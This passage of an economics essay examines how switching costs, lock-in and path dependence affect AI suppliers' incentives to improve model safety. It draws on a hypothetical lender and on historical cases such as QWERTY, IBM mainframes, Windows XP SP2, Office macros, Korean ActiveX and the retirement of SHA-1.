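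A supplier may also stop competing for customers who can easily switch. *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988) models two companies and finds that the one with existing customers typically concentrates on serving them and leaves new buyers to its rival. Klemperer describes a milder version, the "fat-cat" effect. When a company must charge old and new customers the same price, a large customer base makes it more inclined to profit from the customers it has than to cut its price for new ones.

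The leading AI companies don't seem to have reached that point. Anthropic's rapid growth among American businesses in 2026 suggests that suppliers still have much to gain from new customers. That gives them a reason to listen to buyers who can easily switch, but this reason may weaken once most businesses have chosen a supplier.

### Reputation and future sales

A supplier whose current customers are all locked in may still worry about what future customers will hear. Rasmusen's unfinished draft *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989) summarises a well-known argument by Klein and Leffler. In this argument, customers can't check a product's quality before they buy it, but they refuse to return to a company that has sold them a bad one. The company therefore maintains quality as long as it expects to profit more from repeat business than from the one-time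 gain of cutting quality.

Switching costs weaken a supplier's incentive to do safety work because fewer customers leave after a bad experience. Suppose a supplier could save $10 million once by skipping that work, and discounts future profits at 10% a year. If every customer would leave in response, the supplier does the work as long as its profits exceed $1 million a year, since $1 million a year forever is worth $10 million today. If 80% of the business is locked in, the supplier loses only a fifth of its profits by skipping the work, so it does the work only if those profits exceed $5 million a year.

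New customers can make up for this if they learn how the supplier treated the old ones. A buyer choosing a model might ask existing customers how the supplier responded when they reported a safety problem. Farrell and Klemperer suggest that companies can build a reputation for treating old and new customers alike, which buyers can check fairly easily for prices. It is harder to check whether an AI supplier took a safety complaint seriously, particularly if the customer who complained signed a confidentiality agreement.

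Arie and Grieco (2014), in *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, say companies in markets like this choose between "harvesting" loyal customers and "investing" in new ones. Farrell and Klemperer explain that companies tend to invest in fast-growing markets, where future customers are worth more, and to harvest when they are short of cash and need money now. They cite research finding that, during recessions, the American supermarket chains under the most financial pressure raised their prices relative to other chains.

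That research concerned prices, and there is no comparable study of AI companies and safety. But the research suggests that a supplier's good behaviour during a boom is weak evidence of how it will behave later. An AI company that loses its funding could raise prices or cut the staff who investigate safety complaints, and locked-in customers would have trouble responding to either.

### Harm that buyers do not notice or do not bear

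Some buyers wouldn't demand a safer model even if switching were free, partly because they may not notice the harm. A borrower whom the lender should have refused may not default for years, and by then the lender may blame the economy instead of the model. If the lender recognises only half of the $250,000 a year that the rival would save it, it expects to save $250,000 over two years instead of $500,000, so it would stay even if switching cost only $300,000.

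Other people may also bear much of the harm. Suppose the yearly harm, $400,000 with the current model and $150,000 with the rival, now includes losses to applicants whom the model wrongly rejects, and the lender bears only a quarter of it. Moving to the rival still prevents $250,000 of harm a year, but it saves the lender only $62,500, or $125,000 over two years. A switching cost of $150,000 would therefore keep the lender with its current model. Even with no switching cost, the lender would stay if the rival charged $70,000 a year more.

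In such cases, making it easier to switch suppliers does little for safety. It could even make things worse, if lenders moved to a cheaper model that wrongly rejected more applicants. A law that made the lender compensate those applicants would raise the lender's own saving back to $250,000 a year, provided that the applicants discovered the mistake and claimed. The lender would then switch if doing so cost $150,000 but not if it cost $600,000, so liability can also fail on its own.

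In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest case, an early discount makes up for later exploitation, but it doesn't compensate outsiders who are harmed. A lender's discount, for example, does nothing for a rejected applicant. Competition for new customers could therefore fully compensate every lender while the applicants lose.

### How lock-in can help a cautious supplier

When a safeguard protects outsiders at the customer's expense, the supplier may need some power over its customers to keep the safeguard in place. Suppose the lender's supplier has fixed the model's mistakes and charges the same price as its rival. It then adds a safeguard against fraud and cyberattacks, but the safeguard also blocks some of the lender's harmless requests, which costs the lender $200,000 a year. If switching would cost $600,000, the lender complains but stays. If it could switch for $100,000, it would move to a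 rival without the safeguard unless the supplier removed it.

Anthropic faced a version of this choice over its data retention rule. It thought the rule could drive away business, so it evidently believed its customers could leave, and it eventually changed the rule. A supplier with more power over its customers might have kept the original rule, although that wouldn't necessarily have made outsiders safer.

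Weaker competition can also make it easier for companies to pay for quality. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that when buyers can't observe quality before they buy, competition for customers can drive prices so low that companies lose the extra profit that made high quality worthwhile. An AI price war could likewise remove the incentive to do safety work that customers can't see. As a remedy, Kranton proposes an industry association that can limit entry, set standards and punish members that break them, but limiting entry could also shut out a supplier with a safer model.

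A moderate switching cost can sometimes benefit even the buyer. *Bilateral Relationships Governed by Incomplete Contracts* (Bac, 1997) models a buyer who tries out a seller on a short first contract before deciding whether to continue. The seller makes an extra effort during the trial only if it expects a good return afterwards. A buyer who could leave for free would drop the seller after the trial and get another low-priced trial from someone else. Sellers foresee this and don't agree to the arrangement. With a switching cost or a cancellation fee, the seller can believe that the buyer will stay if the seller is good, so it has a reason to make the extra effort.

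An AI supplier might likewise put more work into adapting its safeguards to a bank if it expected the bank to stay a customer for several years. But Bac's result holds only for certain switching costs and contract lengths. If the switching cost is very large, the seller gains all the bargaining power and the buyer gets nothing from the relationship.

Rasmusen's draft contains rough notes on another possible benefit of switching costs. A company that loses every customer after one accidental failure has no reason to restore its quality, but a company that keeps some of them does. The argument is unfinished, and the notes also cover cases in which a company with locked-in customers keeps selling low quality after a mistake. For AI, it would matter whether the remaining customers could tell that the supplier had fixed the fault.

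In all these arguments, lock-in lets a supplier be careful but doesn't make it do so. The supplier can use the lender's reluctance to leave to keep an unpopular safeguard, but also to raise its price or neglect the model. Even a cautious supplier can rely on lock-in only with existing customers. A new lender that dislikes the safeguard can choose a rival, so the supplier still loses sales by being cautious.

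## Why demands for safety tend to come after adoption

A buyer has the most power over a supplier before signing a contract, when it knows least about how the model will perform in its own work. The mortgage lender in the hypothetical example learned what its model's mistakes cost only by using the model, and by then switching had become expensive.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the general form of this problem the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't predict its social effects. By the time those effects are apparent, the technology is often too embedded in the economy and society to control easily. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this is partly because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest in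 keeping it obstruct control. At the lender, such a group might be the managers whose processing times depend on the model always giving an answer.

The dilemma is worse for a buyer that learns about a harm only after change has become too expensive. Suppose the lender's switching cost starts at zero and grows by $50,000 a month. A safer rival would save it $250,000 a year, and at any point the lender expects two more years of use, so it would pay up to $500,000 to move. The switching cost reaches that limit after ten months. If the lender discovers the mistakes in month six, it leaves at a cost of $300,000, but by month twelve moving would cost $600,000, so it stays.

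The lender would have less time if it did most of its adapting in an early burst, as the older research on factories and offices suggests. If $400,000 of the cost came in the first three months and the rest built up evenly, the cost would pass $500,000 between the seventh and eighth months. If the lender adapted more slowly, at $25,000 a month, it would have 20 months.

The dilemma doesn't arise if buyers know about the harm beforehand. Before most businesses bought a language model, people knew that these models make things up, so the lender could have tested for guessing before it signed. It would have had more trouble predicting how many guesses its staff would miss and what those would cost. A late adopter can also learn from earlier ones if they are willing to talk about their mistakes. And the dilemma weakens if change stops getting harder or periodically gets easier. Collingridge's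 own answer was to prefer technologies that people could correct after discovering a mistake, rather than to get better at predicting consequences.

### How a small early lead can decide the outcome

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur studied how early choices can become permanent across a whole market. He imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, other drivers join it, until everyone drives on that side. It needn't be the better side, and offering a few drivers a small reward to change would achieve nothing.

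Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives numbers for the version of this model that Arthur published in 1989. Half of all adopters prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, and they arrive in random order. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from the technology it prefers or 8 from the other. Every ten earlier adopters of a technology add 1 to its payoff, for example because its makers learn from experience how to improve it. Someone who prefers B will therefore choose A once A is more than 20 adopters ahead. The table shows one possible sequence and the payoffs for the next adopter who prefers B.

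| Adopters so far | Chose A | Chose B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Next choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | B |
| 200 | 106 | 94 | 18.6 | 19.4 | B |
| 401 | 211 | 190 | 29.1 | 29.0 | A |
| 501 | 311 | 190 | 39.1 | 29.0 | A |

A lead of 21 for A after 401 adopters is not very surprising, much like getting 211 heads in 401 coin tosses. But from then on everybody chooses A. At that point, a subsidy of just over 0.1 would have persuaded the next adopter who preferred B to choose it. A hundred adopters later, the subsidy would have to be more than 10.

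Neither technology is better for everyone in this version. Arthur also considered a case in which the market settles on the worse one. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and nobody tries B. Someone who arrives after 90 others gets 19 from A, but would have gotten 31 from B if the other 90 had chosen it.

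The market for AI models doesn't look locked in like this. Turnover among the most popular models on OpenRouter was rapid in 2025, so an early lead evidently didn't last. Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that such lock-in is generally rare, partly because companies in network industries have strong incentives to make their products work together. Arthur's process could still operate inside one organisation. Once one team at the lender has written prompts and obtained approval for a model, a second team saves money by choosing the same model, even if another would suit its work better.

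### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to a typewriter from 1867 whose typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, jammed when struck in quick succession. Christopher Sholes, one of its inventors, rearranged the keys to reduce the jamming. Later designs avoided the problem altogether, and some rival machines used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can form more than 70% of English words.

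In David's account, it was too late by then. Touch typing had appeared in the late 1880s, and people learned it on QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout they expected to find in offices. Although manufacturers could now change a keyboard cheaply, typists could not easily learn a new layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

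Similarly, changing an AI model is usually easier than changing the work around it. A supplier that wants the lender's business may find it easier to offer a model that behaves like the old one than to persuade the lender to work differently.

David also presented QWERTY as the wrong choice, citing wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout from the 1930s, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. Their article *Typing Errors* (1996), in the American free-market magazine *Reason*, described the problems with the Navy study. The study compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 given more training on QWERTY. It used the first test as the Dvorak group's starting speed but the average of the first four tests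 as the QWERTY group's, which by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's top expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one himself.

Liebowitz and Margolis put more trust in a 1950s study for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten similar typists who practised on QWERTY.

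This is good evidence that offices were right not to retrain their typists. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis didn't answer David's explanation of how QWERTY became the standard, which depended on who taught people to type. Puffert also cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, though a keyboard can be somewhat worse than its rivals and still not be worth replacing.

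Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. According to the blog post *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked in 2009 for cases of people in an experimental market sticking with an inferior product, and found none. But participants in an experiment don't spend a year building their work around a product before someone offers them a better one.

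### Which early choices are mistakes

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. The lender's choice of model could be an example of any of them:

- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. The lender picks one of two equally good models and keeps it because changing would cost money.
- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that it would. The lender regrets its model, although it chose sensibly with the information it had.
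- **Third-degree:** the error is remediable. Either someone could have known better and had a practical way to avoid the mistake, or correcting it now would bring more benefit than it costs, and yet nobody acts.

Liebowitz and Margolis think that only third-degree path dependence shows a market failing, and that it is rare because someone who spots the error can profit by correcting it. Arthur's example assumes that nobody owns either technology, but most leading AI models have owners. If B had an owner, the owner could spend 63 on discounts for the first 20 adopters, making B as attractive to them as A is when A has no users, and then collect up to 948 from the next 80. Similarly, moving costs the lender $100,000 more than it saves, so the rival supplier could win the account with a discount of slightly more than $100,000.

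But a rival has to know that the discount will be profitable. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new, and describes a case in which even a known inefficiency lasted for decades. British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Research cited by Puffert estimated that modern wagons and related equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons, and the mines owned many of them and had rights protected by law. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both industries. Puffert thinks this may be third-degree path dependence but isn't certain, because nobody had estimated what it would have cost to change the law and the ownership sooner.

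Whether the lender's original choice was an avoidable mistake depends on what it could have learned beforehand. It was a mistake if a $20,000 test on incomplete applications would have revealed the guessing. If the costly errors came from a kind of application that nobody had seen before, the choice was a case of second-degree path dependence. Many businesses are probably somewhere in between, since the tendency to guess was well known but its cost in their own work wasn't. Staying now isn't a mistake for the lender, because switching would cost more than it saved.

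The answer changes if other people are harmed, because Liebowitz and Margolis count benefits to society as a whole. Suppose the rival's model would also spare wrongly rejected applicants $200,000 a year. Over two years, moving would then be worth $900,000 in total, or $300,000 more than it cost. This would be a remediable error if some arrangement costing less than $300,000, such as a liability law, could make the lender account for the applicants' losses.

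Even when nobody has made a mistake, a buyer in the lender's position lacks a credible threat to leave.

### How retirement changes the calculation

AI suppliers force their customers to change models, about every 12 months in Verint's case, whereas typists never had to learn a new keyboard every year. Casey and colleagues note that retiring a model affects every product built on it.

Suppose the lender's supplier retires its model. Moving to the supplier's next model would cost $450,000 and moving to the rival would cost $600,000, so leaving would cost only $150,000 more than staying. The lender can now credibly threaten to leave, because the rival would still save it $500,000 over two years if the supplier's next model makes as many mistakes as the old one.

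The retirement reduces the avoidable harm the supplier can leave in place without losing the account from $300,000 to $75,000 a year. The lender's threat to leave works even if it expects its next model to last one year, because leaving would save it $250,000 for an extra $150,000. Without a retirement, one year of savings would fall far short of the $600,000 cost of leaving.

Verint's experience suggests that leaving a supplier can take little extra work. Verint had to find and test a replacement anyway, and it tested its old supplier's newer models the same way as other suppliers' models.

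Retirement also eases Collingridge's dilemma, because the lender can leave more cheaply when it also has a year of its own records to learn from. But some harms take longer than a year to appear. If a borrower defaults after three years, the lender may have changed models three times since approving the loan. The supplier can reply that its current model is different from the one that approved the loan, and it may be right. Frequent retirements therefore restore the lender's bargaining power but make some of its knowledge out of date.

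That power doesn't last long. Once the lender has spent $450,000 on its supplier's next model, leaving costs another $600,000. The lender also needs time to carry out its threat to leave. If moving to the rival would take five months and the supplier retires the old model in four, the threat is weak. Casey and colleagues describe the time available for migrations as short.

Easy upgrades can also weaken the lender's position. If the supplier made its next model so similar to the old one that upgrading cost only $50,000, leaving would cost $550,000 more than upgrading, which exceeds the $500,000 that leaving would save. The cheaper upgrade would leave the lender $400,000 better off, but the lender could no longer credibly threaten to leave. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines never has a supplier retire the model, so it has to decide for itself when to reconsider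 its choice.

### What retirement leaves in place

A standard can outlast all the equipment built to it. Puffert explains that the most common distance between rails, 4 feet 8.5 inches, goes back to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, although engineers have usually favoured a wider track. Railways almost never replace all their trains and track at once, so anything new has to fit what is already there, and the width stays the same.

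Businesses also replace the parts of an AI system at different times. When the lender's model is retired, the new one has to work with the existing harness. If engineers rebuild the harness the following year, they will design it around the model the lender uses by then, so a two-outcome design could outlast many models.

Verint's old model, Claude 3 Haiku, was also the standard for its replacement, Qwen3-32B, which abstained less often. If Verint now sets its limit on "I don't know" answers relative to Qwen3-32B, a model that abstains as often as Claude 3 Haiku did might fail.

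The lender's risk committee may have to review any new model, but the current supplier already has a contract and has passed the security checks. A rival would still need to do both, which accounts for some of the extra $150,000.

Learning a new model's weak spots doesn't restore the practice reviewers have lost at deciding difficult applications, or bring back staff who have left the lender. Offices kept using QWERTY even after changing the machines became cheap, because they would have had to retrain people.

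Retirement therefore weakens supplier lock-in more than behaviour lock-in. Suppose the rival's safer model declines to judge doubtful applications, and the lender would have to spend $400,000 on new procedures to handle them, in addition to the $600,000 it costs to leave. Choosing the rival would then cost $1 million, which is $550,000 more than accepting the supplier's next model, so the lender would stay. If it built those procedures before the next retirement, it could afford to choose a safer model then.

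## What software history shows about fixing safety late

Around 1970, many American government offices were in much the same position as a lender whose supplier retires its model. They owned IBM 1400-series mainframes (large central computers), but IBM had moved on to its 360 and 370 families, which were not very compatible with the old machines. IBM supplied a program that let a 360 imitate a 1400, but government auditors advised offices to redesign their systems instead. An office that upgraded therefore faced much of the work of switching suppliers even if it stayed with IBM.

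*Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement* (Greenstein, 1990) measured how this affected IBM's sales. The main estimates use 559 to 613 mainframe purchases that federal offices made between 1972 and 1983. Before the purchase, each office had computers from at most one maker. A statistical model predicted which of five makers the office would choose, allowing for factors such as the computer's size and intended use.

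Offices tended to buy again from the maker they already used. IBM seemed to be an exception, since it gained less than its rivals did from being the existing supplier, even though in private industry it kept about 90% of its customers and other makers kept 60% to 80%. The difference among offices came largely from which IBM machines they already had. Offices with a 360 or 370 bought from IBM again about as readily as other makers' customers bought from those makers again. By the model's estimates, having a 360 or 370 made the odds of choosing IBM over any given rival about ten times higher. IBM had no measurable advantage in offices that had only its other machines.

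This supports the idea that a supplier loses its hold on customers when its own upgrade is as disruptive as switching suppliers. In the published version, Greenstein (1993) says the study may be the first to measure statistically how incompatibility affects competition.

The amount an office had already spent with a maker made little difference to whether it switched. One explanation is that the main cost of switching was one-time, such as training staff on a new operating system. If AI is similar, a business may become tied to a supplier with its first large application, and later ones may strengthen that tie less than one would expect.

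But Greenstein couldn't separate switching costs from satisfaction, because a customer who likes a supplier also buys from it again. Government rules also make the evidence harder to interpret. Agencies complained that the officials who supervised purchases ignored the cost of converting software, and ignoring it would have encouraged offices to switch suppliers. Cabral and Greenstein (1989), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, pointed out that ignoring these costs also has a benefit, because the existing supplier loses its built-in advantage and has to bid more competitively.

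### Why the most complex users moved last

In the early 1990s, businesses began moving from mainframes to client-server systems, which divide work between desktop computers and shared machines called servers. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, followed 12,545 American workplaces that had a mainframe in 1989. By the end of 1994, about 60% had added server equipment, by the study's broader measure. The survey had recorded only 1,857 of the 12,545 workplaces (15%) removing their last mainframe. The true figure may be higher, since about 2,500 workplaces dropped out of the survey.

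Bresnahan and Greenstein rejected lock-in by mainframe makers as the main explanation for why workplaces were slow to leave mainframes. Lock-in should have made the workplaces that relied most on the makers' own software the last to leave. Those workplaces did start later, but there was only very weak evidence that they finished later. Independent companies' software that ran on only one make of mainframe was a bigger obstacle to finishing. IBM rewrote its important programs for the new systems, while small software firms often found their markets too small to justify the work.

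Bresnahan and Greenstein blamed the delay mainly on what they called "co-invention", the work users do to make a new technology useful to them. A company might have to redesign its jobs and procedures, or even its dealings with customers. Workplaces that used computers mostly for scientific calculation moved first, because few other people's jobs depended on how the programs worked. Those that had written their own complex databases and communication systems were the slowest to start. Banks, insurers, and state and local governments tended to start and finish late, although Bresnahan and Greenstein thought that such users had the most to gain in the long run.

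Computer department staff might also have caused delay by resisting a system that made their skills less valuable. In workplaces with complex systems, a larger share of software written in-house predicted a later start, with a typical difference in that share adding 10% to 15% to the expected wait. A larger share did not predict a later finish, which suggests that the staff needed time to work out how to rewrite their programs and then did so without further delay.

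Co-invention costs resemble behaviour lock-in because most of the expense is inside the buyer's own operation. The study is weaker evidence about how such moves end, because most of the workplaces still had a mainframe when the data stopped. It also concerns a technology that buyers wanted because it was useful to them, and they may put off a safety improvement for longer if most of the benefit goes to somebody else.

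### Why suppliers ship first and add security later

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Anderson argued that insecure software often resulted from sensible business decisions. He summed up the policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". This policy made sense because of how the software market works. Software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, it becomes more valuable as more people use it, and users find it expensive to leave. The company that gets in early can therefore win most of the customers and keep them.

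Security can also get in the way of developers, whom a new platform most needs to attract. Customers bought Windows partly because so many programs ran on it, so Microsoft had to please the developers. Strict limits on what a program could do would have made their work harder. AI suppliers face similar pressure, because a model that always answers is easier to build software around than one that sometimes declines. A developer who tries both may prefer the first long before anyone has measured how often it makes mistakes.

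Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem if buyers can't judge security. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price drops to $1,000. A supplier that made its AI model more careful would have the same trouble charging more for it.

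Anderson found that the value of independent evaluation depended on who paid for it. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for rating secure computers, the government evaluated products it would use itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the supplier paid a commercial laboratory and could look for the one that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and thought the scheme had failed in all of them.

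Who pays for failures also matters. When customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

Anderson argues from examples and doesn't measure how much security the market failed to provide. The argument about early entry fits AI imperfectly because popular models have lost their lead within months, so a supplier can't count on keeping customers just because it arrived first. The argument about buyers who can't judge quality fits better, since a short trial may not reveal how often a model guesses.

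### Windows XP Service Pack 2

Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 with its built-in firewall switched off. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet by exploiting a flaw in Windows, without anyone having to open a file. According to an interview with the team in Thurrott's *Programming Windows*, the project that became Service Pack 2 (SP2) began when people still vividly remembered Blaster and an earlier worm, Slammer, and more attacks seemed likely.

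In September 2003, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said customers were "frustrated by vulnerabilities" and also by the patches meant to fix them, as Redmond Magazine's *Ballmer Microsoft Humbled by Recent Security Problems* (2003) reported. In October, Microsoft (2003) announced that SP2 would protect computers even if their owners had not installed the latest patches. It planned to release the update in the first half of 2004 but released it that August.

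SP2 turned the firewall on and tightened the default settings of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser. Many programs had relied on the old settings. *Windows XP SP2's Trail of Broken Apps* (Bekker, 2004) reported that Microsoft had listed 47 programs that seemed to stop working and 38 that behaved differently. The lists included backup and antivirus software that many companies used, and several of Microsoft's own products. Microsoft had spent nine months working with other software makers to prevent such problems, but it said it would not compromise on security to avoid all of them. This was unusual for Microsoft. *Boo Hoo Hoo for Victims of XP SP2* (Seltzer, 2004) noted that the company normally worked very hard not to break old programs, especially those of its largest customers.

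Microsoft also published a testing kit (Bekker, 2004, *Microsoft Publishes Application Compatibility Kit for XP SP2*) and let organisations block the automatic installation of SP2 for 240 days. eWeek's *Push Is Coming to Shove for XP SP2 Deployment* attributed the delay to customers' complaints. Most companies had still not moved to SP2 when the period was about to end in April 2005. CRN's *Business Adoption Of Windows XP SP2 Still Low* reported a survey of 136,000 computers at 251 North American companies, which found SP2 on only 24% of the machines running Windows XP.

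Broken programs explain only part of this. TechNewsWorld's *Companies Moving Cautiously on Microsoft's SP2 Update* reports that AssetMetrix, the firm that did the survey, had estimated that companies would have compatibility problems on about 10% of their Windows XP computers. Some analysts thought the figure was too low, and the failure of one important program can lead a company to delay the update on every machine. But businesses had to test their programs whether or not any would break. In a survey covered by InternetNews' *Enterprise Foot-Dragging on XP SP2*, a third of IT managers had more than 100 programs to worry about. Verint likewise had to test its old prompt to learn that it still worked.

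The safer version of Windows therefore arrived a year after Blaster, and most companies still hadn't installed it eight months later. Some of the customers whose complaints had helped bring it about were among those delaying it. An IT manager can want a more secure Windows and still put off installing it because the company can't risk breaking its payroll program.

### Macros in Office documents

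A macro is a small program inside a document. It can save an accountant hours of copying figures between spreadsheets, but it can also install malicious software. The Melissa virus spread through macros in Word documents in 1999, and criminals were still emailing infected documents more than twenty years later. By then, Office disabled macros by default but showed a button to enable them, and a convincing message could persuade someone to click it.

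In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button that let users enable them with one click. Security specialists had wanted this for years. But businesses used macros in order forms, budgets and reports that staff downloaded from websites or received from other companies, and some of those macros stopped working as the change rolled out. In early July, Microsoft reversed the change, citing user feedback, and security specialists objected. Microsoft said the pause was temporary and resumed the rollout later that month, with clearer instructions for users and administrators.

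The block itself stayed much the same. Companies could mark a location as trusted, so an accountant could keep using a necessary spreadsheet while a stranger's attachment remained blocked. Such exceptions are valuable because they keep one department's old process from determining the default for everyone, but somebody has to decide which files deserve trust.

The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Attackers had started to prepare for the block before it reached most users, partly by switching to other kinds of file. So the block made one common attack harder but did not reduce attacks overall by the same amount.

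### ActiveX in South Korea

South Korea took about two decades to undo a security system that had been reasonable when it began. In the late 1990s, American export rules limited the strength of encryption in web browsers sold abroad, so South Korea developed its own encryption method, SEED. Banks delivered it through ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let a web page install a program on the visitor's computer. Customers also needed a digital certificate from an approved issuer to sign transactions.

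ActiveX programs had broad access to a computer, so a malicious or badly written one could do great damage. Because banks, shops and government offices asked visitors to install ActiveX programs, people got used to clicking "yes". ActiveX also worked properly only in Internet Explorer, which made it hard to use another browser or an Apple computer.

The original reason for the system largely disappeared when the United States relaxed its export rules in 2000. But by then, websites, certificate companies and regulations depended on it. Keechang Kim, a law professor at Korea University, campaigned and sued for access through other browsers, but lost. Even Microsoft had trouble changing ActiveX. When it released Windows Vista in 2007 with tighter security, many Korean banking sites didn't work, and officials advised people to put off upgrading.

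Pressure from the president eventually had more effect. In 2014, President Park Geun-hye complained that foreign fans of a Korean television drama couldn't buy the clothes they had seen in it, because Korean shopping sites required certificates. Regulators soon began to relax the rules. A revised law ended the approved certificates' special legal status in December 2020.

Many bank sites had meanwhile replaced ActiveX with ordinary downloadable programs. These worked with more browsers, but security researchers later found serious flaws in some of them. The banks no longer relied on Microsoft's technology but still required customers to install security software before using their sites. A business would be doing much the same if it changed its AI supplier but kept a process that demands an answer to every question.

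### The retirement of SHA-1

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate that an issuing company has signed. Before signing, the issuer uses a mathematical function to reduce the certificate to a short fingerprint. For years most issuers used a function called SHA-1. If an attacker could create two certificates with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless one would also be valid for the fake. In 2005, the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues showed that finding such a pair would take much less work than SHA-1's designers had intended, though still too much to be practical.

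Website owners had little reason to replace their SHA-1 certificates quickly. A new certificate brought them no extra customers, and visitors with old phones or computers might not be able to use it. Switching also couldn't fully protect a site's visitors, because as long as browsers accepted SHA-1 certificates, an attacker could forge one for a site that had already stopped using them.

Browser makers were able to push websites off SHA-1 certificates. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would stop accepting them for websites at the start of 2017. Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published their own plans in September 2014. Chrome began by showing weaker security symbols for sites whose SHA-1 certificates would last into 2016 or beyond, which gave site owners a reason to act before anything stopped working. Issuers agreed to stop selling new SHA-1 certificates from January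 2016, and the main browsers rejected the old ones in the first half of 2017. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first public pair of files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

Some users were not ready even with years of notice. In January 2016, Mozilla had to withdraw a block on new SHA-1 certificates because security products on some people's networks were creating such certificates, and those people could no longer reach secure websites. Soon afterwards, the payment company Worldpay needed new SHA-1 certificates for thousands of card terminals that couldn't use anything newer, and Mozilla agreed to a limited exception.

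If only one browser had rejected SHA-1, some sites would have worked in rival browsers but not in that one, and many of its users would have blamed the browser. Once the large browser makers had announced similar dates, none could gain much by being more lenient. AI suppliers have the same problem with abstention, since customers may move to a rival whose model still answers everything. But browser makers could all check for SHA-1 in the same way, whereas two AI suppliers might both promise "appropriate" abstention and release models that behave very differently.

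### Why Microsoft changed course

A supplier sometimes invests heavily in safety even when its customers are locked in. Most businesses that used Windows on their desktops in 2002 could not easily have switched to another system. In January of that year, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features, in a programme called Trustworthy Computing. The company stopped most new work on Windows for several weeks while thousands of developers learned about security and searched their code for flaws.

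According to MCPmag's *Springboard Upends the Microsoft Roadmap* (2004), the programme's code review seriously delayed Windows Server 2003, and Microsoft blamed work on Windows XP's second service pack (SP2) for pushing the next version of Windows back to 2006. Microsoft probably would not have accepted such delays if it had wanted only publicity. Even so, Thurrott judges that Windows Server 2003 and XP's first service pack "paid lip service" to the programme and that SP2 was the update that put its ideals into practice.

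The worms probably explain the timing best. Code Red and Nimda had caused widespread damage in the months before Gates's memo, and SP2 followed Slammer and Blaster. A worm also makes it much easier for buyers to judge quality. Thousands of companies see their computers fail in the same week and know which product was at fault, and newspapers report it. Microsoft's *Sasser Worm Anniversary & MSRC Learnings* (2005) says the company wrote its plan for responding to security incidents after Slammer and spent months reviewing what happened with Blaster.

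However, worms only affect a supplier's decisions if somebody holds it responsible for them, which customers did partly by complaining. Redmond Magazine's *Security Tops Priorities at Microsoft Partner Conference* (2003) named complaints as perhaps the biggest reason for Microsoft's security plans that year. Like the airlines, Microsoft responded to customers who had few alternatives.

Some customers could switch to other software. After Nimda, the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server software, and a popular free one, Apache, already existed. Microsoft had a strong hold on office desktops but was still trying to win business customers for its servers, and flaws in its products for one market could damage its reputation in the other.

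Customers can also punish a supplier without leaving it, by refusing to buy the next version. Ballmer worried that security problems made people afraid "to do new things". If a company in 2002 kept an old version of Windows for another three years, Microsoft lost a sale, whether or not the company had considered a rival. AI suppliers that charge by use face a similar risk, because a worried bank can keep its contract and send the model less work.

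Government buyers added to the pressure. John Gilligan, then the US Air Force's chief information officer, said publicly in early 2002 that the Air Force would buy from suppliers with better security. He said this after Gates's memo, so it is better evidence of why Microsoft continued the programme than of why the company started it.

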